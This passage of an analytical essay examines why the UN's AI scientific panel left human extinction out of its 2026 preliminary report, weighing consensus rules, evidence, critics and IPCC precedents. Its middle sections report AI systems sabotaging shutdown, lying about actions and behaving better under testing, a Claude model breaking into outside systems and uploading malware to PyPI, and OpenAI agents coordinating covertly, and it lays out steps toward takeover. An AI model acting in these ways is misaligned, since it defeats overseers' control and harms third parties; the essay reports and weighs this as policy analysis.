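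A reporter from the news agency AFP asked whether this went too far, and whether the Panel should at least warn that a certain direction "could be the end of humanity". Bengio answered the part of the question about recommendations, and Ressa talked about governing under uncertainty and said that mistakes with AI aren't always reversible, but neither addressed the end of humanity.

The panel could have discussed extinction without breaking its own rule against making recommendations. Whether AI could cause human extinction is uncertain, but a panel can assess the possibility without telling governments to halt AI development. Members may have worried that discussing extinction would sound like calling for a halt, since many of the people who warn of extinction also want one, but neither co-chair gave this as a reason.

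Bengio doesn't seem to think a risk needs proof before a scientific body can raise it. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026) records him saying in February 2026 that AI scientists, perhaps unlike climate scientists, "don't always agree on what to expect for the future". He added that if a risk could be catastrophic, policymakers need to pay attention even when there are only clues. That would be a good argument for including extinction, so his view of evidence is unlikely to be why it was left out.

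### What governments asked for

At the briefing on 19 June, 35 delegations questioned the co-chairs or commented on their work. No delegate used the word "extinction". By far the most common subject was the gap between countries that have advanced AI and countries that don't. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, asked about access to technology, financing and knowledge sharing. India said that risks "should not become the sole focus" of the Panel's work, and Morocco wanted to hear what AI does for development "and not just the ensuing risks". South Korea asked for "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven" governance.

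Several governments nevertheless gave the co-chairs a chance to discuss the worst cases. Latvia asked which risks would be "the most consequential over the long term", and Poland asked which were most acute and underappreciated. Algeria mentioned experts who warn of systems that are "too powerful and too autonomous". France urged the Panel not to be scared of "sounding the warning bell". Bengio replied to Latvia and Poland that the world was overlooking the range of directions the technology could take and that countries should prepare for all of them, but he didn't say what the worst would be.

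The briefing can't have caused the omission, because it took place only 12 days before publication and the report's figures run only to May, but it is better evidence of what the Panel's readers wanted. Many of the same governments had negotiated the mandate, and in resolution 79/325 they tied the Global Dialogue to sustainable development and to closing digital divides. A report mainly about extinction would have disappointed most of those readers, though a paragraph on the subject would hardly have done so.

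The Panel also needs political support to continue. The General Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at the session that begins in September 2027, and governments are divided about the UN's role in AI. In November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. Panel members who agree with him have a reason to be careful with a first report, and some may have been careful without anyone asking them to.

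### How the rule changes the report

Suppose ten authors writing a report on AI are considering four statements, each more severe than the last. Anyone who accepts one also accepts all the milder ones.

| Statement | Authors who accept it | Everyone must agree | A majority decides | A majority decides, and minority views are reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is already causing serious harm | 10 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
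| AI could help cause a disaster that kills millions | 8 | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| People could permanently lose control of AI | 6 | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control could end in human extinction | 3 | Dropped | Dropped | Reported as the view of three authors |

The same ten people, with the same beliefs, would produce three very different reports depending on the drafting rule. If everyone must agree, the report can include only what the most sceptical author accepts. The number of authors who accept the statement about extinction could rise from three to nine, and the report would still leave it out. Under that rule, the omission is almost no evidence of what most of the authors believe.

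The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (May 2025) proposed different rules for the UN's report. Experts would draft it, and a separate advisory council could then change the wording by a two-thirds majority and add footnotes with dissenting opinions. With ten authors, a two-thirds majority means seven votes, so the statement about loss of control would also be left out. But the three authors who fear extinction could say so in a footnote.

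Authors who need everyone's agreement can also get it by using vague wording. Ten authors might all accept that AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", even if one is thinking of a financial crash and another of the death of everyone, because the phrase doesn't require them to settle their disagreement.

The authors could also report what experts believe instead of making a claim about AI itself. "Some experts think AI could cause human extinction, and others disagree" is true whoever turns out to be right, so the seven authors who reject the statement about extinction could accept this one. The International AI Safety Report takes roughly this approach. Even a strict consensus rule therefore doesn't force a report to leave out extinction. That happens only if the authors also decide not to report the disagreement, or don't think of doing so.

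### Two reports with the same chair

Bengio led both assessments, which makes the comparison useful. For the Safety Report, government nominees advise and comment on drafts, but his writing team produces the text. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024) states that the writers should try to reach consensus, but should also acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees, and present that debate objectively. They can also note dissenting views.

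Like the Safety Report, the UN Panel claims "full discretion" over its content and formally allows dissent. But the Safety Report is explicitly instructed to describe disagreements among experts in general, whereas the Panel's procedure, as Bengio described it, mostly concerned disagreements among its own members. Their wording reflects this difference. The Safety Report attributes the fear of extinction to "some experts", while the UN Panel uses a phrase broad enough for its 40 members to agree on.

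Two reports are too few to prove that the procedure was responsible, particularly as they differ in several other ways:

- Length: the UN Panel's main text is under 40 pages and covers everything from farming to child safety. The Safety Report covers fewer subjects at much greater length.
- Time: the UN Panel wrote its first report in six weeks. The Safety Report's team had an interim edition and a full one behind it when it wrote the 2026 edition.
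- Audience: the UN Panel writes for all 193 member states, many of which mainly want to know how to get access to AI. The Safety Report grew out of a summit about the dangers of the most advanced systems.
- Remit: the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the Safety Report as "designed with a narrow scope". The UN Panel has to cover opportunities as well as risks.

The mandates may also have led to a division of labour. At the June briefing, Britain asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating the Safety Report, and Ressa replied that the Panel had relied on that report's synthesis of risks and would cite it. Panel members who knew that the Safety Report already discussed extinction could have felt less need to discuss it themselves.

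The Safety Report's history suggests that writing time affects how explicitly a report discusses extinction. The British government published the report's principles in February 2024, before any edition came out. The report still became more explicit about extinction between the interim edition and the first full one, under the same chair and without needing a different way of reaching agreement. The UN Panel could likewise be more explicit in its May 2027 report without changing its rules. If the Panel has a year to write and still doesn't mention extinction, lack of time will be a much weaker explanation.

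The need for agreement probably explains the vague phrase "catastrophic outcomes" better than it explains the silence about extinction, since the members could have reported a disagreement without resolving it. The short deadline and broad remit are more plausible reasons that they didn't, though this is inference. The public documents show that governments excluded military AI and policy recommendations, and Ressa has said that consensus pulled the report towards the centre. But neither the resolution nor the Panel's account of its work mentions a decision to leave out extinction, and the co-chairs didn't describe one at either briefing. The working groups' drafts could settle the matter. If the word was in an early version but not a later one, someone objected to it or cut it for space. The consensus rule can't have removed it if no group ever wrote it down.

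## The case against including extinction, and the replies

At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, alongside the UN General Assembly, AFP asked members of the UN Panel about recent warnings, such as Jacob Coxon's, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joëlle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that scientists should work out what they do and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to AFP's report in New Vision. Ressa complained that people talk about AI as if either everything is going to die or the risk "doesn't really matter". She thought the truth was more complicated and that the debate was turning into ideology.

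Bengio made a more useful distinction for official reports, between what scientists know about AI's risks and what they can only extrapolate from that evidence. Experts still disagree about the extrapolations, he said. He added that the trouble with shouting is that other people can shout too. He wanted a "global rational discussion" of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

In AFP's account, none of the three called extinction impossible or asked for reports to leave it out. The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, which came out the same day, mentions extinction. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes a passage in which the Panel writes that some experts consider "human marginalisation or extinction" plausible, that others dismiss such scenarios as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate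 of their likelihood exists. This is close to the wording of the International AI Safety Report. Less than three months after leaving extinction out of its *Preliminary Report*, the UN Panel had reported the disagreement without trying to settle it.

Tucker and colleagues think the Panel should not have relied on such a contested idea. Other critics would also keep extinction out of official reports, or at least not make it prominent. Their reasons range from the state of the evidence to the motives of the people who raise the subject.

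### The lack of direct evidence

A scientific assessment reviews research, and no researcher has observed AI causing anything like extinction. No AI system has killed large numbers of people on its own initiative, or kept lasting control of anything important against people's will. The experiments and incidents so far are about whether people can control AI systems, and several more things would have to happen before everyone died. Even people who are very worried accept part of this argument. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, has considered loss of control the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but its *'Warning shots' for AI* acknowledges that recent incidents did no significant damage.

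Some of the evidence comes from shutdown tests, in which a model working on a task learns that someone is about to switch it off. The UN Panel reported that AI systems in laboratories had overridden their own safety instructions to avoid being switched off, as Rudaw noted. In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It still sabotaged the mechanism in 7 of 100 runs when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

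These results are better evidence that models sometimes put finishing a task ahead of an order to stop than that they want to survive. Neel Nanda and a colleague at Google DeepMind repeated the test and found that the instructions were ambiguous, because the model had also been told to finish its task. Once they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models complied. Palisade later found that some models resisted even under explicit instructions, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of the resistance. Nanda still sees at least a 10% chance of human extinction, so he evidently doesn't think the danger depends on these tests.

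In deception studies, researchers give a model a reason to mislead people, such as a rule that prevents it from getting a high score, and then compare what it says it did with what it actually did. Models have lied about their actions, hidden their abilities, and behaved better when they recognised a test. These findings make other safety tests less reassuring, but they can't show how often a model would deceive people in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to encourage deception.

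The incidents of 2026 happened on real systems. Anthropic disclosed four in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

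Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested whether this explained its behaviour by rerunning the episode from various points with stronger signs that the internet was real. These signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned its way to a convenient belief and was reckless in pursuing its task. But it found no sign in any of the four incidents that Claude had coordinated with other agents, tried to evade oversight or pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

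In a separate test of Mythos 5, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The OpenAI incident went further, because its agents did coordinate and hide. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that there were 1,200 agents. Some described giving up their own reward as a "sacrifice" for the "collective", and they passed their work on to two later generations of agents that operated undetected for weeks.

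The table sets this evidence against the steps that a takeover ending in extinction would require.

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI system disobeys instructions | Laboratory tests and real incidents |
| It breaks into outside systems | Incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic |
| It works with other agents and hides what it does | The OpenAI incident, for several weeks |
| It pursues a goal of its own | Disputed. The UN Panel thinks current training can produce such goals, but Anthropic found none in its four incidents |
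| It keeps running when people try to stop it | No known case outside tests |
| It gains lasting power over people | None |
| Everyone dies | None |

METR looked at the fifth step in early 2026, when it assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's (2026) summary, the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, which run without the company's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very robust.

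Companies' own assessments also conclude that the present risk is low, but their reasoning is not very comforting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. The argument starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities for acting covertly, followed by claims about how likely they are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the harm. Anthropic admits that the models' covert abilities might be greater than it believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

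Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR states that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions didn't change.

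A model that is safe because it is weak may not stay safe, since companies are working hard to make models stronger. METR took a similar view of a related danger, that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for early warning.

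This also limits how much the lack of a disaster so far can prove. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will eventually be deadly, and that even in that case there was a 95% chance of getting through 2026 without a catastrophe, because the systems were still too weak. After a year without one, this person should lower the 5% only to about 4.8%. A year without a disaster is weak evidence for safety, because it was likely either way.

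The usual reply to the objection is the evidence dilemma. Direct evidence that an AI system can kill everyone would have to come from a system able to do it, so anyone who insists on that evidence might get it too late to use it. António Guterres made a more general version of the point when the *Preliminary Report* came out, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

The dilemma alone is not enough to justify including extinction. Someone who fears an alien invasion could also argue that proof will come too late, but that would not merit a chapter in a scientific report. The argument needs evidence for at least the early steps, and in 2026 there is some. Acting on weak evidence can also do harm. A long pause in AI development might delay a cure for a disease, and the people who would have needed it matter as much as those the pause might protect.

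But mentioning a possibility in a report has far fewer downsides than acting on it, so it should require less evidence. The UN Panel's brief separated what the incident showed from what might follow in more capable systems. It neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. The lack of direct evidence is a good reason to label extinction clearly as a possibility rather than a finding, which is roughly what Bengio asked for in New York, but not a good reason to leave it out.

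### Probabilities that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more specific objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). If two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a probability of extinction from AI deserves the same treatment. They consider three ways to justify one:

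- Past cases: an insurer can price a car policy because many similar drivers have had accidents. Humanity has never built a superintelligence, and comparisons such as the animals that humans drove to extinction are too loose to yield a rate.
- Theory: scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids because they understand how asteroids move and what an impact does. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems and societies will behave.
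- Judgement: experts can simply say what seems likely to them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting numbers as feelings in a precise form.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much, because overestimates of rare events are very hard to notice. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of fifty unrelated disasters whose real chance is 1 in 10,000. Almost certainly none will happen. But even if 1% were correct, none would happen about 60% of the time, so the result is barely evidence that the forecaster was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

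Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may build or publish owes them reasons they can examine and dispute, and that an expert's hunch doesn't qualify. They worry about treating extinction as so bad that even a tiny probability of it outweighs every other concern, because that would justify almost any policy.

The experts' own estimates support the case against including extinction. After two months of discussion, the two sides in the 2023 forecasting debate still gave medians of 0.12% and 20%. Whether that gap matters depends on the policy. Among eight billion people, a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would prevent about a million expected deaths if the risk were 0.12%, and 160 million if it were 20%. A rule that AI companies must report serious incidents could be worth its modest cost at either estimate. A worldwide halt to AI development, which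 could also cause deaths by delaying useful technology, might be worth it at 20% but not at 0.12%.

People who defend expert judgement reply that a probability can be useful even if it isn't based on a count of past cases. The writer Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), argues that a probability expresses a belief and doesn't imply any particular amount of evidence. A person can give heads a 50% chance on a coin they have tested a thousand times, and also on a coin they know is biased in an unknown direction. An expert who refuses to give a number will still say "unlikely" or "a real possibility", which is just as subjective and harder to compare. Alexander also notes that some forecasters do measurably well on events without exact precedents, such as elections and wars. That shows judgement can work without a base rate, but those forecasters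 can learn from how earlier questions resolved, and there are no past human extinctions to learn from.

Governments already use judgements of this kind. American intelligence analysts have to estimate whether a leader will invade a neighbouring country, which has no reliable base rate either. Their rules assign probability ranges to ordinary words, so that "very unlikely" means a chance of 5% to 20%. Analysts are also expected to explain separately how confident they are and why. An AI report could likewise say, for example, that extinction this century is very unlikely, but that its authors have low confidence in that judgement. Readers would learn more from this than from a bare 5% or no estimate at all.

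Leaving out every number still involves a judgement, because a government that makes no preparations for a danger is acting as if it were very unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by favouring policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs, such as better defences against cyberattacks. Many people who worry about extinction would support these policies but doubt that they are enough.

The UN Panel's brief mentions extinction even though it accepts the main point of the objection. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, according to the Panel's page on it, and in a passage quoted by Tucker and colleagues, the Panel writes that no reliable estimate exists. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against basing a costly policy on a particular figure, but their case against telling governments that experts disagree is weaker.

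### Attention to present harms

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that talk of AI destroying humanity suited technology companies and got in the way of regulating the harm AI was already doing. They also thought it encouraged countries to race to develop a technology that sounded all-powerful, and let a narrow group of executives and engineers dominate the discussion.

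Some of the people left out of that discussion live in poorer countries. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that imported AI tools can hold back local products and leave the continent dependent on Western software, designed by people who know little about the places where Africans will use it. The paper predates ChatGPT and isn't about extinction, but it explains why extinction can look like a preoccupation of rich countries. In July 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology and a former Indian diplomat, similarly warned on the UN website that places without strong institutions, skills and data may get job losses and more inequality from AI instead of its benefits, and come to rely on systems "built without them in mind".

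Some of the harm from AI is direct and has already happened. In January 2023, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help train ChatGPT to avoid such material.

This objection depends on the claim that talking about extinction makes people care less about everything else. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their analysis plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then reported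 how concerned they were about different risks.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms, whichever headlines they had read. The experiments were large and assigned headlines at random, so they are good evidence that the public can worry about both.

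The survey doesn't tell us much about diplomats. A participant can report being very worried about ten things at once without having to choose among them. A delegation at a summit has a few days, a small staff and a text of limited length, so a paragraph on one subject can easily displace a paragraph on another. Diplomats also follow instructions from their governments, whatever headlines they have read. And the participants came from two rich countries, while the complaint is partly about who sets the agenda for everyone else.

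Diplomats' actions so far give the objection little support, because talk of extinction is unlikely to have pushed present harms off their agenda. At the June 2026 briefing on the UN Panel's work, no delegate used the word "extinction", and the most common subject was the gap between rich and poor countries. Since 2023, summit declarations have moved away from catastrophe and towards access and growth.

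The Panel's choice of its first brief is a better example for the critics. It had listed subjects such as the environment and child safety, but its first brief was on loss of control. Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel chose this incident over the others it could have examined. A small group of unpaid or part-time experts can't write about everything at once, so some other subject probably did have to wait. But the incident was real and had crossed company and national borders, and extinction seems to take up very little of the brief.

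Leaving extinction out doesn't by itself make room for present harms either. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, points out that the *Preliminary Report* doesn't significantly discuss the people who label data and moderate content, or their working conditions, and refers to human-labelled data mainly as "a bottleneck" for developers. The *Preliminary Report* doesn't contain the word "extinction", so the people *Time* wrote about were missing from it for some other reason.

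The objection is therefore reasonable if it is about how much space extinction gets. A report that gave half its pages to extinction would serve most governments badly, but a few sentences with sources on both sides would hardly be a distraction.

### Who benefits

Many critics also ask who benefits from attention to extinction. Having an interest in a claim is a reason to give someone's word less weight, which matters here because so much of the evidence is expert opinion. It doesn't settle whether the claim is true, since a tobacco company could fund an accurate study and an honest campaigner could be mistaken.

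Salvaggio calls warnings of existential risk "free advertising" for the AI industry. Tucker and colleagues argue that companies hype their models when they report their own failures as startling behaviour by a machine, and that competitors join in by announcing that they can't safely test theirs either.

Some evidence suggests that companies can benefit from warning about distant dangers. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that powerful AI needed regulation, and later that month he signed the statement on extinction. In June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act, which would have placed obligations on the company's existing products. A company can warn of a remote danger without taking on the expense of complying with binding rules, so it is useful to check which actual rules it supports.

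Advertising is a poor explanation for the warnings in general. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 led to questions from Congress and a bill to "ban superintelligence", as 80,000 Hours recounts, and few companies would seek that kind of attention.

Others in the industry play down the danger, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang did in September. Barral, who asked people not to invest in fear, works for a company that trains some of the most advanced models. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than $100 million to support American candidates who oppose strict AI rules. So one leader of a company can sign a warning while another funds opposition to strict rules. Anyone who dismisses Coxon because of his industry's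 interests would have to dismiss Barral too, and would still have as much reason to examine the evidence.

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports close ties between the UN Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such conflicts deserve full disclosure, but it is unclear which way they would have pushed the Panel on extinction, since the Panel left the word out in July and used it in September.

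### The complaint about human responsibility

Salvaggio mainly objects to how the UN Panel describes AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The Panel's 2026 definition describes machines that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor anyone who sets them. Salvaggio thinks this makes AI look as if nobody made it. For example, when the Panel writes that chatbots developed sycophancy, it hides the role of the companies that trained them on human ratings, saw that they flattered people and released them anyway.

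Tucker and colleagues apply the same criticism to the September brief. They argue that a company should expect harmful shortcuts if it gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules. They see the Hugging Face incident as a failure of security and oversight, which the law can already remedy through corporate liability. In their view, talk of extinction is unhelpful because it makes an ordinary question about who should pay seem like a mystery about machines.

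This is a serious criticism of the language in both documents, although Tucker and colleagues quote a passage in which the Panel attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The Panel also discusses liability, but thinks it raises difficult questions, including what to do about losses too large for one firm to cover. Human extinction is the extreme case of that problem, because a court can't award damages when nobody is left to sue. Liability could only work by deterring companies in advance.

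Anthropic's experiments suggest that the model's behaviour matters as well as the company's precautions. The company accepts that its incidents wouldn't have happened if it had cut the models off from the internet as intended. But when it recreated one of the exercises, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to about 30% of the time. The set-up was the same, so the difference came from the models. Anthropic is still responsible because it trained all three, but better containment alone wouldn't have changed what they tried to do, so it is consistent to blame the company and also worry about what its systems might do later.

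### Rival governments

Some people also suspect that talk of extinction helps one country against another, for instance by justifying rules that would slow a competitor. The public positions of the United States and China don't fit this suspicion very well.

American officials have mostly treated talk of AI safety as a threat to their country's lead in AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That September, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Both spoke before the incidents of 2026. The previous administration took a different position. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in November 2024 President Biden agreed with Xi Jinping that humans,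 not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

China has both warned about losing control of AI and demanded access to it. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to stay under human control and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, a clear reference to American restrictions. A framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024 includes the risk that AI will one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Most of the takeover argument thus appears in an official Chinese document, so the subject can't be only a Western obsession. But China also sponsored the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on helping poorer countries build AI expertise, which doesn't mention such dangers, and it may expect that approach to win it more friends.

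Beijing could call talk of extinction an excuse to keep China behind, and Washington could call it an excuse for the UN to restrict the United States. A scientific panel that depends on both governments therefore has some reason to be careful with the word, though care may not prevent selective quotation. Two days after the New York event, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published Chen (2026), *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ("AI 'doomsday theory' refuted by UN experts"). The article itself was milder than its headline and included Bengio's remark that experts still disagree. Readers who saw only the headline would have thought that the UN's scientists had rejected the idea of extinction, when they described it as disputed in their own brief that same week.

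## How other science bodies have treated worst cases

Climate scientists and nuclear researchers have also had to tell rival governments about disasters that nobody has seen. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to assess climate research, has sometimes left the worst outcomes out of its main figures, so this practice isn't unique to AI. In the best-known case, however, the IPCC told readers what it had left out and why. The UN Panel didn't do this for extinction in its *Preliminary Report*.

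### How the IPCC writes and approves a report

Governments agree on the outline of an IPCC report and help nominate authors. An elected bureau of climate experts then chooses the authors. Outside experts volunteer to review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second, along with a draft summary. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the authors consider every comment, and the IPCC publishes all comments and replies when the report is complete. A full cycle takes five to seven years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021). The UN Panel had about six weeks for its first report.

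At the end of an IPCC assessment, government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the authors, until they agree on the wording. Any change must be consistent with the chapters (IPCC, 2024). Governments "accept" the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating them line by line. An alarming finding can therefore stay in a chapter but be left out of the summary, the part that ministers are most likely to quote.

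Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers by consensus, as Mach, Freeman and colleagues note in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), so one determined delegation can keep a sentence out. When governments were approving the summary of the IPCC's latest Synthesis Report, Finland wanted it to say that fossil fuels were the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. People who had seen disputes like this advised the UN Panel to keep science and policy apart.

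The 2026 International AI Safety Report also mentions extinction in a chapter but not in its summary. Governments do not approve that summary line by line, so authors evidently can leave extinction out of a summary even without that process.

### Confidence and likelihood

In their *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010), Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues gave authors two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence describes how well founded a finding is, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence, how consistent it is, and how much experts agree. Likelihood is a probability expressed in words. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very unlikely" means at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%.

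The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 would be "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, and the AI experts' 3% would be "very unlikely". But under the guidance, authors should give a likelihood only if their confidence is high, and forecasts this far apart would hardly justify high confidence. If the processes behind an outcome are poorly known or impossible to measure, authors shouldn't give a level of confidence either. They shouldSpecify the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and explain what the outcome depends on. Extinction from AI would almost certainly get "limited evidence, low agreement".

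That label wouldn't be a reason to drop the subject. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report extreme outcomes, because even improbable ones can matter a great deal if they are very large or irreversible. They reserve low-confidence findings for "areas of major concern" and ask authors to explain why they include them. Authors who consider extinction far-fetched could still argue that it isn't a major concern, so the guidance leaves the decision to them.

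### Sea-level rise in 2007 and 2021

In 2002 the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it began to flow into the sea several times faster. Computer models of the time couldn't reproduce this. In its fourth assessment, published in 2007, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, and stated that this range excluded rapid changes in ice flow.

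The report gave a rough estimate of the omission's possible effect. If ice flow sped up in line with temperature, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 cm higher. Larger values were possible, but the report gave no upper limit because the process was too poorly understood.

The 59 cm figure was never meant as a maximum, but readers could easily mistake it for one. Because the top figure in the 2001 assessment had been 88 cm, a hurried reader might have concluded that the danger had shrunk. An engineer who designed a flood barrier for 59 cm would have relied on a figure that left out one of the main ways the barrier could fail.

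| Assessment | Projected rise by about 2100 | Treatment of faster ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9 to 88 cm | Range excludes changes in the flow of the West Antarctic ice sheet |
| 2007 | 18 to 59 cm | Range excludes rapid changes in ice flow, and the authors give no upper limit |
| 2013 | 28 to 98 cm | Collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet might add several tenths of a metre |
| 2021 | 28 to 101 cm | A separate worst case approaches 2 metres |

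The ranges cover different emissions scenarios and start from slightly different years, so they aren't strictly comparable. The IPCC called its 2021 range "likely", which means there is up to a one-in-three chance that the real figure for a given scenario will fall outside it.

In 2021, the IPCC presented its worst case for sea-level rise separately, as a low-likelihood, high-impact possibility. It could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 with very high emissions, but it had low confidence in these figures. They were based partly on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight, and partly on the judgement of 22 ice-sheet experts, with more weight given to those who had done well on test questions with known answers.

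The IPCC therefore used expert opinion about a worst case that nobody could model reliably, and governments approved a summary that included it. So an official report can include a worst case based on expert judgement, even if governments must approve the text line by line. But the experts were judging ice sheets, which scientists have measured for decades, and a 2-metre rise in sea level, though ruinous for many coastal cities, would be far less severe than extinction.

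### "Erring on the side of least drama"

The 2007 range may be part of a pattern. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to understate dangers because they value restraint and dispassion, and so demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. They call this "erring on the side of least drama".

One paper reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what later happened. The 2001 assessment projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank much faster than the models had simulated. IPCC projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds about 1,670 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere.

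Other results fit this pattern less well. Temperatures rose roughly as projected. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, and its statements on hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of a later group of ten specialists. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they have only a few cases and that other explanations are possible, such as the climate changing faster than models based on the past would suggest. Several of the comparisons also share much of their data, so they don't independently confirm each other. The review is good evidence against the accusation that the IPCC routinely exaggerates, but weaker evidence that scientists' temperament explains the underestimates.

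Scientists can be criticized for a dramatic warning that doesn't come true, but rarely for saying too little about a remote danger. Brysse and colleagues also examine a case from February 1992, when NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that winter. The weather turned warmer, no hole appeared, and critics accused the scientists of raising a false alarm.

Ressa described something similar on the UN Panel, saying that its members didn't drift towards the most alarming claim. Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. But people who study extinction from AI often chose the subject because it worried them, which would push their estimates upwards. Brysse and colleagues' findings therefore give reason to expect caution from a mixed panel, but they don't justify raising every estimate of extinction risk.

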